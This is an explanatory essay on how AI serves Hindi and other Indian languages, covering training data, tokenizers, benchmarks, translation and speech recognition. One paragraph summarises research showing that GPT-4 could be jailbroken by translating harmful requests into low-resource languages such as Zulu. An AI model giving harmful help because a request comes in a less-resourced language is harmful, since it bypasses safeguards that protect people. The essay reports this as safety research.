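# Balendu Sharma Dadhich on AI, Indian languages and the digital divide

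## Dadhich and the place of Indian languages in computing

Balendu Sharma Dadhich (बालेन्दु शर्मा दाधीच) writes in Hindi about technology. He is associated with the subject of this section, which is how well computers, and lately artificial intelligence, serve people whose daily language is Hindi, Tamil, Bengali or another Indian language rather than English.

Beyond that description, his career and opinions remain unconfirmed. Thirteen searches of the web, news sites and Wikipedia, under both common spellings of his name, found no page by or about him. The searches ended early, so he may well have published a good deal on AI and Indian languages. But without any of his texts, there is no way to list his articles and talks, or to say whether he thinks AI threatens or helps these languages, or whether he ever changed his mind. The arguments below come from other people.

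Whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for Indian languages is a fair question even without Dadhich's answer. The hopeful case is that cheap machine translation could give people who cannot read English the textbooks, legal papers and software they have gone without because human translators are slow and expensive. Chandrasekhar (2026) makes a similar argument in *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language*. He writes for the Anuvadini Foundation, a company under India's education ministry, and reports that its translation engine has processed more than 1.5 billion pages and that the foundation has translated more than 700 school textbooks into regional languages. These are the foundation's own counts of its output, and they don't show whether students learned more by studying in their own languages.

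AI could also weaken Indian languages. If AI tools work noticeably better in English, each improvement gives people another reason to switch to English for work, study and dealings with the state, and a written language needs those uses to stay alive. AI could strengthen some languages while weakening others. Hindi, with by far the most speakers, is probably among the safer ones.

### Speakers, and a divide made of language

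The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled languages", including Hindi but not English. The 2011 census also counted 99 non-scheduled languages, according to *Perspective* (2026), a programme on the Indian parliament's channel, Sansad TV. The total of 121 is consistent with the "at least 120" given by Gordon (2024) in *India's population speaks over 100 languages*. Much larger figures, such as the 1,369 in Chandrasekhar's article, count "mother tongues", a census category that includes local dialects.

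Microsoft put the number of native Hindi speakers at "over 422 million" on an undated page from the Windows 10 years, using the 2001 census total. The 2011 census counted about 528 million, or roughly 44% of the population. That figure includes speakers of Bhojpuri, Rajasthani and dozens of other mother tongues that the census groups under Hindi, and software that handles newspaper Hindi may work poorly for a Bhojpuri speaker.

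In the 2011 census, about 260,000 Indians, or 0.02%, reported English as their mother tongue. Far more know it as a second or third language, but Chandrasekhar estimates that nearly 90% of Indians don't know English. The census is now fifteen years old, and it doesn't measure whether people can read a tax form in the languages they say they know.

The digital divide is the gap between people who can use digital services well and people who cannot. India has made a lot of progress on the part people usually picture, the lack of a signal or a phone. Chandrasekhar cites an industry survey for 2024 that found 886 million internet users. For many of them, the remaining barrier is language or literacy. A farmer with a good phone and a good connection who reads Hindi but not English still can't fill in a crop insurance form that is in English.

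How many people are in that position is harder to say. The same survey found that 98% of Indian internet users access content in Indian languages, but a bilingual engineer who watches one Marathi film belongs to the 98% too. A more telling result is that 57% of urban users prefer regional-language content to English. (Microsoft's page goes too far in the other direction. Read literally, it has every native Hindi speaker in the country struggling with digital tools.)

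The supply side is more lopsided. Chandrasekhar cites figures from the web-analytics firm W3Techs that put Hindi at 0.07% of the world's web domains. Roughly 7% of people speak Hindi as their mother tongue, so its share of domains is about a hundredth of its share of people. Counting domains misses a lot of Hindi content, such as videos on large American platforms, but the gap is so large that Hindi would still be underrepresented even if the measure were well off.

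### How Indian scripts got onto computers

Computers store text as numbers, and the early standard codes had room for the Latin alphabet and little else. Hindi publishers got around this with special fonts that drew a piece of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in place of each Latin character. The text looked perfect on paper, but the file still contained only Latin characters.

In one widely used family of these fonts, the word भारतीय ("Indian") is stored as "Hkkjrh;". The H draws the left-hand part of the letter भ. The first k draws the vertical stroke that completes the letter, and the second k draws the same stroke again as the long vowel *ā*. So the file records shapes in the order they appear on the line. हिंदी ("Hindi") is stored as "fganh", with the short *i* first, because the sign for *i* is written to the left of ह, although the vowel is pronounced after it. Anyone who opens the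 file without the right font sees gibberish, and a search for हिंदी finds nothing.

Unicode, the international standard that replaced these arrangements, gives every character in every script its own number. The letter भ is number 2349 on any machine and in any font. Unicode stores letters in the order they are spoken. Other software draws them, moving the short *i* to the left and fusing क and ष into the single shape क्ष when a joining mark stands between them. Typists can therefore use different input methods and still produce identical text. One might use InScript, the Indian government's standard layout, while another types "bharat" in Roman letters and picks भारत from a list.

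Some recent Hindi documents still use the old fonts. *हिंदी पाठ के लिए प्राकृतिक भाषा संसाधन के परिप्रेक्ष्य में पूर्व-संसाधन* (किशनपुरी, 2023), a paper on preparing Hindi text for computer processing, is one of them, so a program that extracts its text gets "fganh" where the title has the word Hindi. *स्मारिका* (2024), a commemorative volume from the Department of Official Language, the part of the home ministry that promotes Hindi, has the same defect, so the Hindi for "Government of India" comes out as "Hkkjr ljdkj".

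Devanagari codes do not guarantee clean text either. Text extracted from the PDF of Mailar's (2023) survey of Hindi software and resources, *सूचना प्रौद्योगिकी के क्षेत्र में हिन्दी सॉफ्टवेयर एवं संसाधन*, is in Devanagari, but many letters are wrong, probably because of a faulty character table in the file. In the title, for example, हिन्दी has become गिन्दी. A reader of the printed page would not notice these errors. The three documents are not a representative sample, but all are in educated, official or scholarly Hindi, the kind of text a developer would most want.

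### From menus to models

Once a script works on a computer, someone still has to localize the software, which means fitting it to a language and its conventions, including script, terms, dates and keyboard. Microsoft distinguished localization from "enablement", according to *Local Language Initiatives* (2003), an analyst report by Directions on Microsoft. An enabled program lets the user write in a language and perhaps check the spelling, while the menus and error messages stay in English. A person who reads only Hindi can type a letter in such a program but needs help finding the button that saves it.

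At that time the company planned localized versions of Windows in 14 of the 18 languages then in the Eighth Schedule. The schedule's last four languages were added soon afterwards. Business Standard's *Microsoft to promote local language computing* reported that by 2014 the company had localized both Windows and Office in 14 Indian languages and was looking for non-governmental organisations to help publicize the work.

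Microsoft's first AI features covered far fewer languages than its menus did. According to the company's Windows 10 page, its tool for translating whole slide presentations supports Hindi, Bangla (Bengali) and Tamil, and the voice assistant Cortana translates into those languages and Urdu. Dictation works in any text field with a keyboard shortcut, but for Hindi the page directs users to a separate plug-in that runs only in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. This is a seller's page about old products, so it isn't a guide to what Microsoft offers now, but it does show that adding AI support was a further and harder task even after the company had localized its software.

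The state has worked on the same problem. Governance Now's *How India uses AI in the field of culture and languages* describes Technology Development for Indian Languages as a long-standing government programme. Its better-known successor is Bhashini, the government's platform for translation and speech technology. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, presents Bhashini as a support for governance, healthcare and education.

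AI is a harder problem than character encoding because it requires knowledge of how a language is used. Unicode lets a machine identify a character as भ, but it carries no information about what a word means or which word is likely to follow. In early language technology, specialists supplied that knowledge by hand, as dictionaries and grammar rules. IIIT Hyderabad's *Language Tech Through the Ages* traces the move from those rules to statistical methods, which find patterns in large amounts of text, and then to the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's systems. As a result, the main constraint on building systems for a language shifted from the supply of specialist work to the supply of text.

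A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write and translate. Given "the capital of India is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The material the model learns from, such as text or speech, is its training data. For English, as FLAME University points out, developers can draw on news sites, blogs, forums and Wikipedia, but they have far less for Indian languages.

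A shortage of training data should cause the most trouble where a language works differently from English, as Hindi often does. In राम ने रोटी खाई ("Ram ate bread"), the verb takes a feminine ending to agree with रोटी (bread), because ने after Ram's name blocks agreement with him. A model that has seen too few such sentences, or that carries over patterns from English, may make the verb masculine. In *Grammar as Infrastructure for Indian AI*, a research poster from the technical university IIT (BHU) in Varanasi, Tripathi attributes errors of agreement and meaning to models learning from text alone, and argues for building in formal grammar as a foundation. This explanation is plausible for weaker models, but the proposed remedy is more doubtful, since English models became fluent without such a foundation by training on more text, and the same could hold for Hindi if enough text exists.

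Early experience confirmed the gap between typing in Indian languages and having software understand them. In the spring of 2023, anyone with a phone could already type a question to ChatGPT in Devanagari, but Shaastra, a science magazine from IIT Madras, reported that the chatbot struggled to reply in Indian languages.

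## English-dominated training data and how language models handle Hindi

Organiser (2022) lists Dadhich in that year's media awards, for science and technology in print, and credits him with six books and more than 1,500 articles. The award notice does not include his views on AI in Hindi.

Many people complain that AI models learn mostly from English and therefore answer worse in Hindi. Medha Bhashika's *Status of AI in Indian Languages*, a page from the Central Institute of Indian Languages, describes language applications as built mainly on English and large datasets for Indian languages as still lacking. In *Why Generative AI Still Struggles With Indian Languages*, Chhapia finds the gap obvious outside English and the major Latin-script languages. ThePrint's *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026) reports that models still struggle with many Indian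 languages.

Training data could be mostly English without models answering poorly in Hindi. A model trained on very little Hindi might still answer well in it if enough of what it learned in English carried over.

### What gets into the training data

Most language model developers start with a copy of the web. The best-known free copy comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that labels its pages by language. In its crawls from 2024 and 2025, English made up over 40% of pages and Hindi about 0.2%. Nearly a fifth of the world's people speak English as a first or second language, so its share of pages is a little more than twice its share of speakers. Hindi's share of pages is about one thirty-fifth of its share of speakers, even counting only native speakers. Telugu and Marathi have more than 80 million native speakers each, but each makes up only a few hundredths of a percent of pages.

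Developers discard most of those raw pages. They filter out menus, spam and duplicates, but a rule that works for English can delete good Hindi text. For C4, a widely used English dataset, Google's engineers kept only lines ending in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. Hindi sentences usually end in a vertical bar, the danda (।), so the same rule would have deleted nearly all Hindi prose from the multilingual version. In *mT5*, Xue and colleagues (2021) describe replacing it with a rule based on line length.

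Other losses are harder to fix. The program that identifies each page's language can easily mislabel Bhojpuri as Hindi, or Hindi typed in Roman letters as some other language. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, had speakers and other volunteers inspect samples from 205 single-language collections and found that at least 15 contained no usable text. Pages in the old Hindi fonts are also likely to be lost, because filters process their text as strings like "Hkkjr ljdkj", which look like junk.

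Then the developer decides how much of each language to keep. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 listed every language that made up at least 0.005% of the model's training data. English made up almost 90%. The list included Slovenian, which has about two million speakers, at 0.01%, but not Hindi. This is an extreme case, because Meta intended the model for English and warned that it might not suit other languages. A year later, Hindi was the only Indian language among the eight that Llama 3.1 officially supported.

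FLAME University notes that companies short of Indian-language text resort to "creative methods" to get it. An obvious one is to machine-translate English text. That gives a model more Hindi sentences to learn from, but adds little information about India beyond what was in the English text.

### How much carries over from English

A model shares facts across languages rather than keeping a separate store for each. Training pushes words that appear in similar contexts towards similar internal representations, and pages that mix languages or set a text beside its translation help the model link the two vocabularies. A model trained on thousands of English pages about photosynthesis can therefore explain it in Hindi after training on only a few Hindi pages about it.

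In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 processes other languages internally. They gave it simple tasks, such as translating a French word into Chinese, and checked which word each successive layer of the network favoured. The middle layers often favoured the English word, although the task involved no English. The Chinese word became the favourite only near the end. They didn't test Hindi, and Llama 2's training data was unusually heavy in English, but the result shows how a model can rely on English while writing in another language.

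A model that can state a fact in one language may fail to state it when asked in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman et al., 2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, including Hindi. It asked models about each fact in that language and then in the other eleven, without documents to consult. A model scored only if it answered correctly in both the original language and the new one. The best models of 2025 did so about half the time.

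This is the part of the complaint that I would expect to last longest if one looked only at the mechanism.

Textbook science appears in English so often that language models can also answer questions about it in other languages. But a state scholarship rule or a local festival may appear online only a handful of times, in one language, and a model can miss it when asked in another.

### Tokens and the cost of a Hindi sentence

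Chhapia's point about script also relates to how language models process text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tokenizers start with bytes, the units in which computers store files. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, "Hindi" takes 5 bytes and हिंदी takes 15, because each of its five characters (ह, ि, ं, द and ी) needs three.

The tokenizer's designers then run it over a large sample of text. It finds the most frequent pair of adjacent units, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a mostly English sample, "Hindi" soon becomes a single token, but the bytes of हिंदी may have been joined only into separate letters, or fragments of letters, by the time the vocabulary is full.

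Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures the result. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in twenty languages, under the old tokenizer and the new one. These are the counts for English and four Indian languages:

| Language | Old tokenizer (GPT-4) | New tokenizer (GPT-4o) | New count relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 |
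| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.9 |

The greeting has 17 words in Hindi, so its fertility, or tokens per word, fell from about 5.3 to 1.8, counting punctuation. The English version, also 17 words long, has a fertility of about 1.4. One greeting is a tiny sample, but the drop is large. OpenAI kept this tokenizer for GPT-5.

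Developers usually pay by the token, so under the old tokenizer the Hindi greeting cost more than three times as much as the English one. It now costs about 30% more. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 24,000 Hindi words at 5.3 tokens per word, and about 70,000 at 1.8. A tokenizer designed for Indian languages can do as well or better. The Bengaluru company Sarvam reported 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word across ten such languages for its Sarvam-1 model, also in 2024.

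Hindi text now needs only slightly more tokens than English, while Telugu still needs nearly twice as many. Using fewer tokens doesn't by itself make answers more accurate, because a model can tokenize Hindi efficiently even if it has learned little of what is written in Hindi.

### How good the answers are

Fluency is the easiest quality to notice in a model's Hindi, but fluent text can still have other faults. Tripathi lists light verbs among the features of Hindi that models trained only on text handle badly. A light verb follows the main verb and slightly changes its meaning. For example, पढ़ लो means "read it for yourself", while पढ़ दो means "read it out for someone else". A model that confuses the two produces a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning. Another sign of poor Hindi is an English idiom translated word for word, such as यह समझ बनाता है for "it makes sense", which no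 Hindi speaker would say unprompted.

A fluent answer can also be false. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found that correctness fell by an average of 18% outside English. That model is long obsolete. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports its scores on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-5 scored about 90% in Hindi, 91% in Spanish and 89% in Bengali. On this kind of knowledge, it did almost as well in Hindi as in Spanish, which has far more text online. OpenAI and its rivals have released stronger models since.

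MMLU is an American exam, however, and includes American law and history. A Hindi translation tests whether a model can use Hindi but covers little of what a Hindi speaker might want to know about India. MILU, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at IBM and AI4Bharat, partly fixes this. AI4Bharat is a lab at IIT Madras whose mission, according to Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem*, is to bring AI for Indian languages to parity with English. MILU has about 80,000 multiple-choice questions, largely from Indian exams, in ten Indian languages and English. GPT-4o did best, averaging 74%. Models did worse on law, governance, arts and humanities than on science, and worse in languages with less text.

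Exam questions can't capture some kinds of cultural knowledge. Shaastra's *At a loss for words?* (2023) describes Narendra Modi greeting the online performer Shraddha Jain with "Aiyyo", a South Indian exclamation that can be inauspicious. The greeting wasn't rude, because Jain performs as Aiyyo Shraddha. A model with a good dictionary but no information about Jain would probably misinterpret it.

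OpenAI tried to measure such knowledge with IndQA, released in November 2025. Experts across India wrote 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, literature, religion and everyday life, in eleven languages and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They also listed what a good answer should contain, and a model marked the answers against those lists. GPT-5 earned about 35% of the available points. OpenAI kept only questions that its strongest models at the time had mostly failed, so the score doesn't measure how often GPT-5 gets Indian culture wrong in general. But it shows that many hard questions remained for a model that scored 90% on the translated exam.

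Safety training may also carry over imperfectly. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) translated 520 harmful requests from English into other languages and counted how often GPT-4 gave usable help. It helped with about 1% of the requests in English, 7% in Hindi, 13% in Bengali and 53% in Zulu. These figures are for a 2023 model, and developers have had three years to respond, but ThePrint still lists safety among the concerns about Indian languages in 2026.

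The best reply to the complaint about English-dominated training data is that it is out of date for Hindi and holds mainly for smaller languages. This reply is largely right about general knowledge and token costs. It is weaker on knowledge of India, where a model may fail less because it reads Hindi poorly than because its training data lacked the relevant facts.

There is much less evidence for the smaller languages. Neither MILU nor IndQA includes Santali, Bodo or Maithili, all scheduled languages. *IndicGenBench* (Singh et al., 2024) included them among 29 languages of the region, testing summaries, translation and question answering, and found a significant gap with English in every language. The models it tested are now old. More recently, on the translated exam where GPT-5 scored 90% in Hindi, it scored 81% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers and little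 text online. Santali has about seven million speakers and its own script, so models probably handle it worse than Yoruba.

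## Machine translation, speech technology and who is left behind

A model that handles Santali badly could still serve a Santali speaker if another program translated the question into English and the answer back into Santali. Speech technology could extend this help to people who can't read in any language. Access matters as well as quality, because a person without a phone can't use even a perfect translator.

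### How a machine learns to translate

*Automated Translation of Indian Languages*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes Sampark, a system that used hand-written rules to translate among nine Indian languages. It analysed the grammar of the source sentence, looked up the words in a dictionary organised by meaning, and generated a sentence in the target language.

Newer systems learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Suppose a corpus pairs मुझे पानी चाहिए with "I want water", and पानी गरम है with "The water is hot". The two Hindi sentences have only पानी in common, and the two English ones only "water". Statistical systems directly counted how often words appeared together in such pairs. A neural system predicts the next word, as a language model does, but it uses the whole Hindi sentence as well as the English words so far. Training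 makes "water" more likely to follow "I want" when the Hindi sentence is मुझे पानी चाहिए. After training on millions of pairs, the system can translate sentences that are not in the corpus.

Some sentence pairs come from texts that people have already translated, such as government press releases, the Bible and film subtitles. Developers find others by searching the web for sentences in two languages that seem to mean the same thing. In *Samanantar* (2022), Ramesh and colleagues gathered 49.7 million pairs between English and 11 Indian languages, about three quarters of them by this kind of search. A system trained on a lot of official prose will probably translate ministry circulars better than everyday conversation.

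Slator's *Indian Machine Translation* notes that open systems for the smaller languages came slowly. In 2023 AI4Bharat and its partners, including Microsoft, released IndicTrans2, the first open model to cover all 22 scheduled languages, along with a corpus of about 230 million sentence pairs. Commercial coverage also grew. Microsoft's first Indian languages for neural translation were Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, and by October 2023 its translator handled 20.

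Large language models have since overtaken the specialised systems, at least for the bigger languages. *WMT24++* (Deutsch et al., 2025) compared both on translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, including Hindi and nine other scheduled languages. A large language model scored highest in all 55. The scores came from automatic measures, and the authors wanted human judges to confirm them. The test did not include the other twelve scheduled languages, such as Odia, Assamese and Santali.

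### What gets lost on the way through English

Translating between 22 languages involves 462 directions, most of which have hardly any parallel text. Few people have ever translated a Konkani document into Assamese, for example. But nearly every language has some text paired with English, so developers often translate from Konkani to English and then from English to Assamese, an approach that needs only 44 directions to cover all 22 languages.

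English lacks distinctions that many Indian languages share. A Hindi speaker asks a teacher आप कब आएँगे? and a friend तुम कब आओगे? In English, both are "When will you come?" Bengali also distinguishes the two, using *apni* for the teacher and *tumi* for the friend. But the program that translates from English into Bengali receives only "you", so it has to guess. If it picks *tumi*, a polite message to a landlord will sound too familiar.

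Translating from Hindi to Marathi through English loses other information in the same way. मैं थक गई हूँ shows that the speaker is a woman, but "I am tired" doesn't. The Marathi translation has to show the speaker's gender again, because a woman says मी थकले आहे and a man says मी थकलो आहे. Hindi and Marathi also both have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's younger brother (मामा and चाचा in Hindi), but both become "uncle" in English.

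One remedy is to let the user choose the level of formality. For *CoCoA-MT* (2022), Nadejde and colleagues collected formal and informal translations of the same English text into six languages, including Hindi, and trained systems to produce whichever the user requested. The systems got the level right 82% of the time on the kinds of text they had trained on and 73% on other kinds. Someone still has to know the right level and remember to set it.

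The other remedy is to translate directly. *BhashaVerse* (Mujadia and Sharma, 2024) presents a model that translates between 36 Indian languages in every direction, with a parallel corpus of 10 billion items. That averages roughly eight million items for each direction, far more than human translators can have produced for most of these pairs, and the paper lists synthetic data among its sources. If a program made a training pair by translating through English, the distinction between आप and तुम may have been lost before training began.

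Even human translations can have this problem. *Samanantar* also includes 83.4 million pairs between Indian languages, obtained by matching sentences that share an English translation. One translator may have rendered "you" as the formal आप and another as the familiar *tumi*, and the two then appear in the corpus as equivalents. A large language model can at least use the rest of a conversation to work out who is speaking to whom. But it may still rely on English internally, as Llama 2 did when translating between French and Chinese, so translating in one step doesn't guarantee that the distinction is kept.

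### A spoken question, step by step

Jugalbandi, a chatbot that Microsoft and Indian partners tested in 2023 in Biwan, a village near New Delhi, shows how the pieces fit together. Firstpost's *India’s AI Push* gives the sequence:

1. A villager sends a voice message on WhatsApp, and a speech recognition model from AI4Bharat turns it into Hindi text.
2. A translation model from Bhashini puts the text into English.
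3. An OpenAI model finds information on the relevant government scheme and answers in English.
4. A translation model puts the answer into Hindi.
5. A synthetic voice reads it out.

The villager hears only Hindi, but the question and the answer both pass through English, with the losses described above.

Speech recognition is the first step, and it limits all the others. A speech recognition model cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of the high and low pitches in each, and predicts the text from the pattern. It learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and for many Indian languages someone has to make those recordings from scratch. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* describes how Karya pays people to make them. One of these workers, Bokale, a 53-year-old Marathi speaker who grinds spices at home for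 a living, used the money to repair her grinder.

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate. It adds up the words that the software substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides by the number of words actually spoken. Take a farmer who says ten words:

मेरी धान की फसल का बीमा अभी तक नहीं हुआ ("My paddy crop has still not been insured")

Suppose the transcript has धन ("wealth") for धान ("paddy") and leaves out नहीं ("not"), so the farmer seems to have insurance. One substitution and one deletion in ten words make a word error rate of 20%. The rate would be the same if the software had dropped का instead of नहीं, but any reader would understand the sentence.

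Errors also build up along the chain. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all three succeed 73% of the time. For five steps, as in Jugalbandi, the figure is 59%. Real steps aren't independent, and some mistakes can be corrected. A good language model could work out that a "wealth crop" is probably paddy, but it can't restore a missing "not" to a sentence that makes sense without it. The synthetic voice sounds just as confident when the answer is wrong, and a user who can't read can't check the transcript.

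Newer systems may skip steps. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which replaced a chain of three models with one that takes in and produces sound. The average delay fell from 5.4 seconds, with GPT-4 in the chain, to about a third of a second. A single model can also detect a worried or sarcastic tone that a transcript would leave out. But a chain leaves text at each stage, which helps developers find where an answer went wrong.

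The direction of translation also matters. In 2022, researchers at IIT Bombay, IIT Madras and IIIT Hyderabad worked together on speech-to-speech translation from English into many Indian languages, according to Research Matters' *National Language Translation Mission* (2022). This suits a recorded lecture, but a villager with a question first needs translation from an Indian language into English.

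### Whose speech the machine understands

Speech recognition error rates for a single language vary widely depending on who is speaking and where. In *Vistaar* (2023), Bhogale and colleagues tested several systems on different collections of Hindi speech. Their own model, IndicWhisper, had a word error rate of about 8% on clean studio recordings and about 27% on recordings from Gram Vaani, a service that rural callers use by phone. Google's commercial system had a rate of about 18% on the studio recordings and 60% on the Gram Vaani recordings. Developers have improved their systems since then, but an error rate for Hindi is still hard to interpret without a description of the recordings.

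Accent is part of the reason. *LAHAJA* (Javed et al., 2024) tested existing systems on Hindi from 132 speakers in 83 districts, many of whom had grown up with another language. The systems did poorly. The paper's own model did better, but it was less accurate for speakers from the north-east and the south, especially when they used names and technical terms. Such words are a large part of any question about a bank, a medicine or a government scheme.

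Code-mixing, the use of two languages in one sentence, adds a further difficulty. A sentence like मेरा payment pending है is ordinary urban Hindi, so speech recognition software has to expect English words at any point, with Hindi pronunciation and sometimes Hindi endings. The transcripts are also hard to score, because "payment" and पेमेंट are both reasonable but a strict count treats one of them as an error.

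For a 2021 competition, Diwan and colleagues published a baseline system with a word error rate of about 32% on Hindi-English and Bengali-English mixed speech, and about 31% on unmixed speech in six Indian languages. The small difference suggests that mixing was not the main problem at the time. But the two tests used different recordings, and the mixed speech came from software tutorials, where speech is more orderly than in phone calls.

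Speech recognition has expanded to more languages very quickly. In November 2025 Meta released *Omnilingual ASR*, which recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. For 78% of them it gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong. This is remarkable because most of these languages had no speech recognition before, but the share of wrong words can be much higher, since one wrong character can spoil a word. If errors fell at random, a 10% character error rate would spoil about 41% of five-character words. Real errors cluster, so the true share is lower.

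### Who uses AI, and what stops the others

Smith and Crampton (2026), both senior executives at Microsoft, report in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South, and that the gap is widening. Their figures come from Microsoft's own estimates, which put AI use in the second half of 2025 at 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South.

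Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that India used Claude more than any country except the United States. But India's use was only about a quarter of what it would be if use were spread evenly across the world's working-age population. More than half of India's use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. These figures cover only one company's product, which programmers favour, but they are consistent with a large group of English-reading engineers in India using AI heavily while most other people there use it little.

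Neither company's figures divide Indian users by language, so the best evidence that language itself matters comes from comparing countries. Misra and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, adjusted for social, economic and demographic differences and found that the share of AI users was about 20% lower where the main languages were low-resource, meaning that they had little digital text or speech for training AI. No such adjustment is complete, and the 20% probably still reflects some other differences, since countries whose languages have little text online also tend to have weaker schools and fewer office jobs. The estimate nevertheless suggests that better language support alone would not close the gap between North and South, because a 20% shortfall is much smaller than the twofold difference between them.

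In India, language is sometimes the only barrier to using digital technology. MultiLingual's *How AI Bridges the Gap Across 22 Indian Languages* retells a BBC report about Vineet Sawant, a delivery driver in Mumbai who speaks Marathi and reads little English. He had to ask colleagues to explain delivery instructions until his employer, the grocery company Zepto, added machine translation to its app. Translation was enough because Sawant already had a phone, a connection, a job and the ability to read Marathi.

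Millions of people with phones are in a similar position. The central government works mainly in Hindi and English, as Gordon points out, so a Tamil speaker may also need a translator to deal with it.

Other people lack a phone of their own or the ability to read, and translation can't supply either. A government survey in early 2025 found that 85.5% of households had a smartphone, but a household's phone often belongs to one person. Among rural teenagers aged 14 to 16 who could use a smartphone, 36% of boys and 27% of girls owned one, according to the education survey ASER 2024. About a fifth of Indians over the age of six couldn't read and write in any language in 2023–24, so even a perfect translation of a menu into Marathi or Hindi wouldn't help them.

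That last group is the best argument for voice. Gupta (2025), in *Voice-led AI*, blames India's digital divide on services designed around screens and literacy, and calls voice an equaliser. This is largely right for Hindi speakers who can't read, and for many blind people too. Microsoft added Hindi to its screen reader, Narrator, partly so that blind people could complete government forms. But "equaliser" is too strong. Voice removes the need to read and type, but people still have to buy a phone, and those with little schooling may still not know which scheme to ask about or when to doubt the answer.

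Voice technology also favours people whose speech the software already recognises. In *Village by village*, Microsoft says that apps and digital assistants can be hard to use in India without Hindi or English, so Hindi speakers have an advantage. Bhojpuri speakers can usually manage some Hindi, as many do with officials, but the Gram Vaani results suggest that the software will recognise their Hindi less accurately. The people who gain least from voice technology may therefore be some of those who need it most, such as older villagers who speak only a local dialect and never learned to read.

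Official language lists don't show how many people are left behind. The Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025) says that government AI platforms support all 22 scheduled languages, but support can mean anything from a text translator to a voice assistant that works over a bad line. According to Slator, speakers of the scheduled languages make up about 97% of the population. The remainder came to about 40 million people in the 2011 census. The number of speakers doesn't determine whether a language is scheduled. Bhili isn't scheduled, though it has about 10 million speakers and Dogri, which is scheduled, has under 3 million.

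The government has begun to build technology for some of the languages outside the list. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) lists Adi Vaani among its national platforms. Before the launch, the exam-coaching company Drishti IAS described the plan as an app to translate speech and text between Hindi, English and six tribal languages (Bhili, Mundari, Gondi, Santali, Kui and Garo). If the app works well, a Bhili speaker could ask a Hindi-speaking official a question without finding a relative to interpret. That will depend on recordings of ordinary Bhili speech, which varies a good deal between districts.

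## What developers and government should do

Requests to AI developers should specify a language, a task and a result, so that people can check whether they have been met. For example, speech software should get at least 85 of every 100 words right when a Bhili speaker calls from an ordinary phone. AI4Bharat's goal of parity with English is nearly as good, because anyone can give a model the same test in English and in Santali and compare the scores. ThePrint reports that Narendra Modi said AI must be "democratized" when he hosted world leaders and technology executives in New Delhi in early 2026, but nobody can check whether a company has done that.

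Members of parliament sometimes ask for this kind of detail. The Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026) responds to Parimal Suklabaidya, who asked how far the government had got in digitising language data and creating open datasets, especially for the languages of Assam. He mentioned Bishnupriya Manipuri in particular, which has about 80,000 speakers and isn't a scheduled language.

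The Department of Official Language opened an Indian Languages Section in June 2025 to connect Indian languages with technology and administration, according to *हिंदी सेवा का अमित दृष्टांत* (2026), a tribute to the home minister, Amit Shah, on the news site Prabhasakshi. The section could start by republishing the department's own documents in Unicode, since the department's 2024 commemorative volume still uses one of the old fonts. This would cost very little and give every developer clean text, and anyone could check the result by searching a file for हिंदी.

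### Collecting speech and text

Most Indian languages have too few old documents to rely on, so someone has to record and write new material. This is the only remedy open to developers that gives a model information it didn't have before.

The work is slow even with public funding. For *IndicVoices* (2024), which Bhashini helped to fund, Javed and colleagues recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in all 22 scheduled languages. Most of it was unscripted, which is closer to how people talk on the phone than sentences read from a screen. By publication, they had transcribed only 1,639 hours, with a median of 73 hours per language, while English speech recognition models are trained on many thousands of hours.

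Developers differ on whether to pay people for language data. Bhashini's Bhashadaan ("language donation") website asks volunteers to read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate text and label images. This is cheap, but the volunteers are likely to be people who can already read and get online. Karya pays its workers. Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that they earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and received a share when Karya resold their data. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised Karya for expanding economic opportunity while building datasets, according to NDTV. He was speaking partly as a customer, since Microsoft gets Marathi recordings from Karya.

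In December 2025 a government committee on AI and copyright proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties. If India adopts the proposal, Hindi novelists and other writers would be paid but couldn't refuse to let developers train on their work.

Consent for one purpose also may not cover another. The Press Information Bureau says material from a government scheme to document endangered languages now helps train AI models. The scheme began in 2013, and a villager who let a linguist record a folk song in its early years was probably not asked about AI. India's 2023 data protection law lets people withdraw consent for the use of their personal data, but deleting a recording from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

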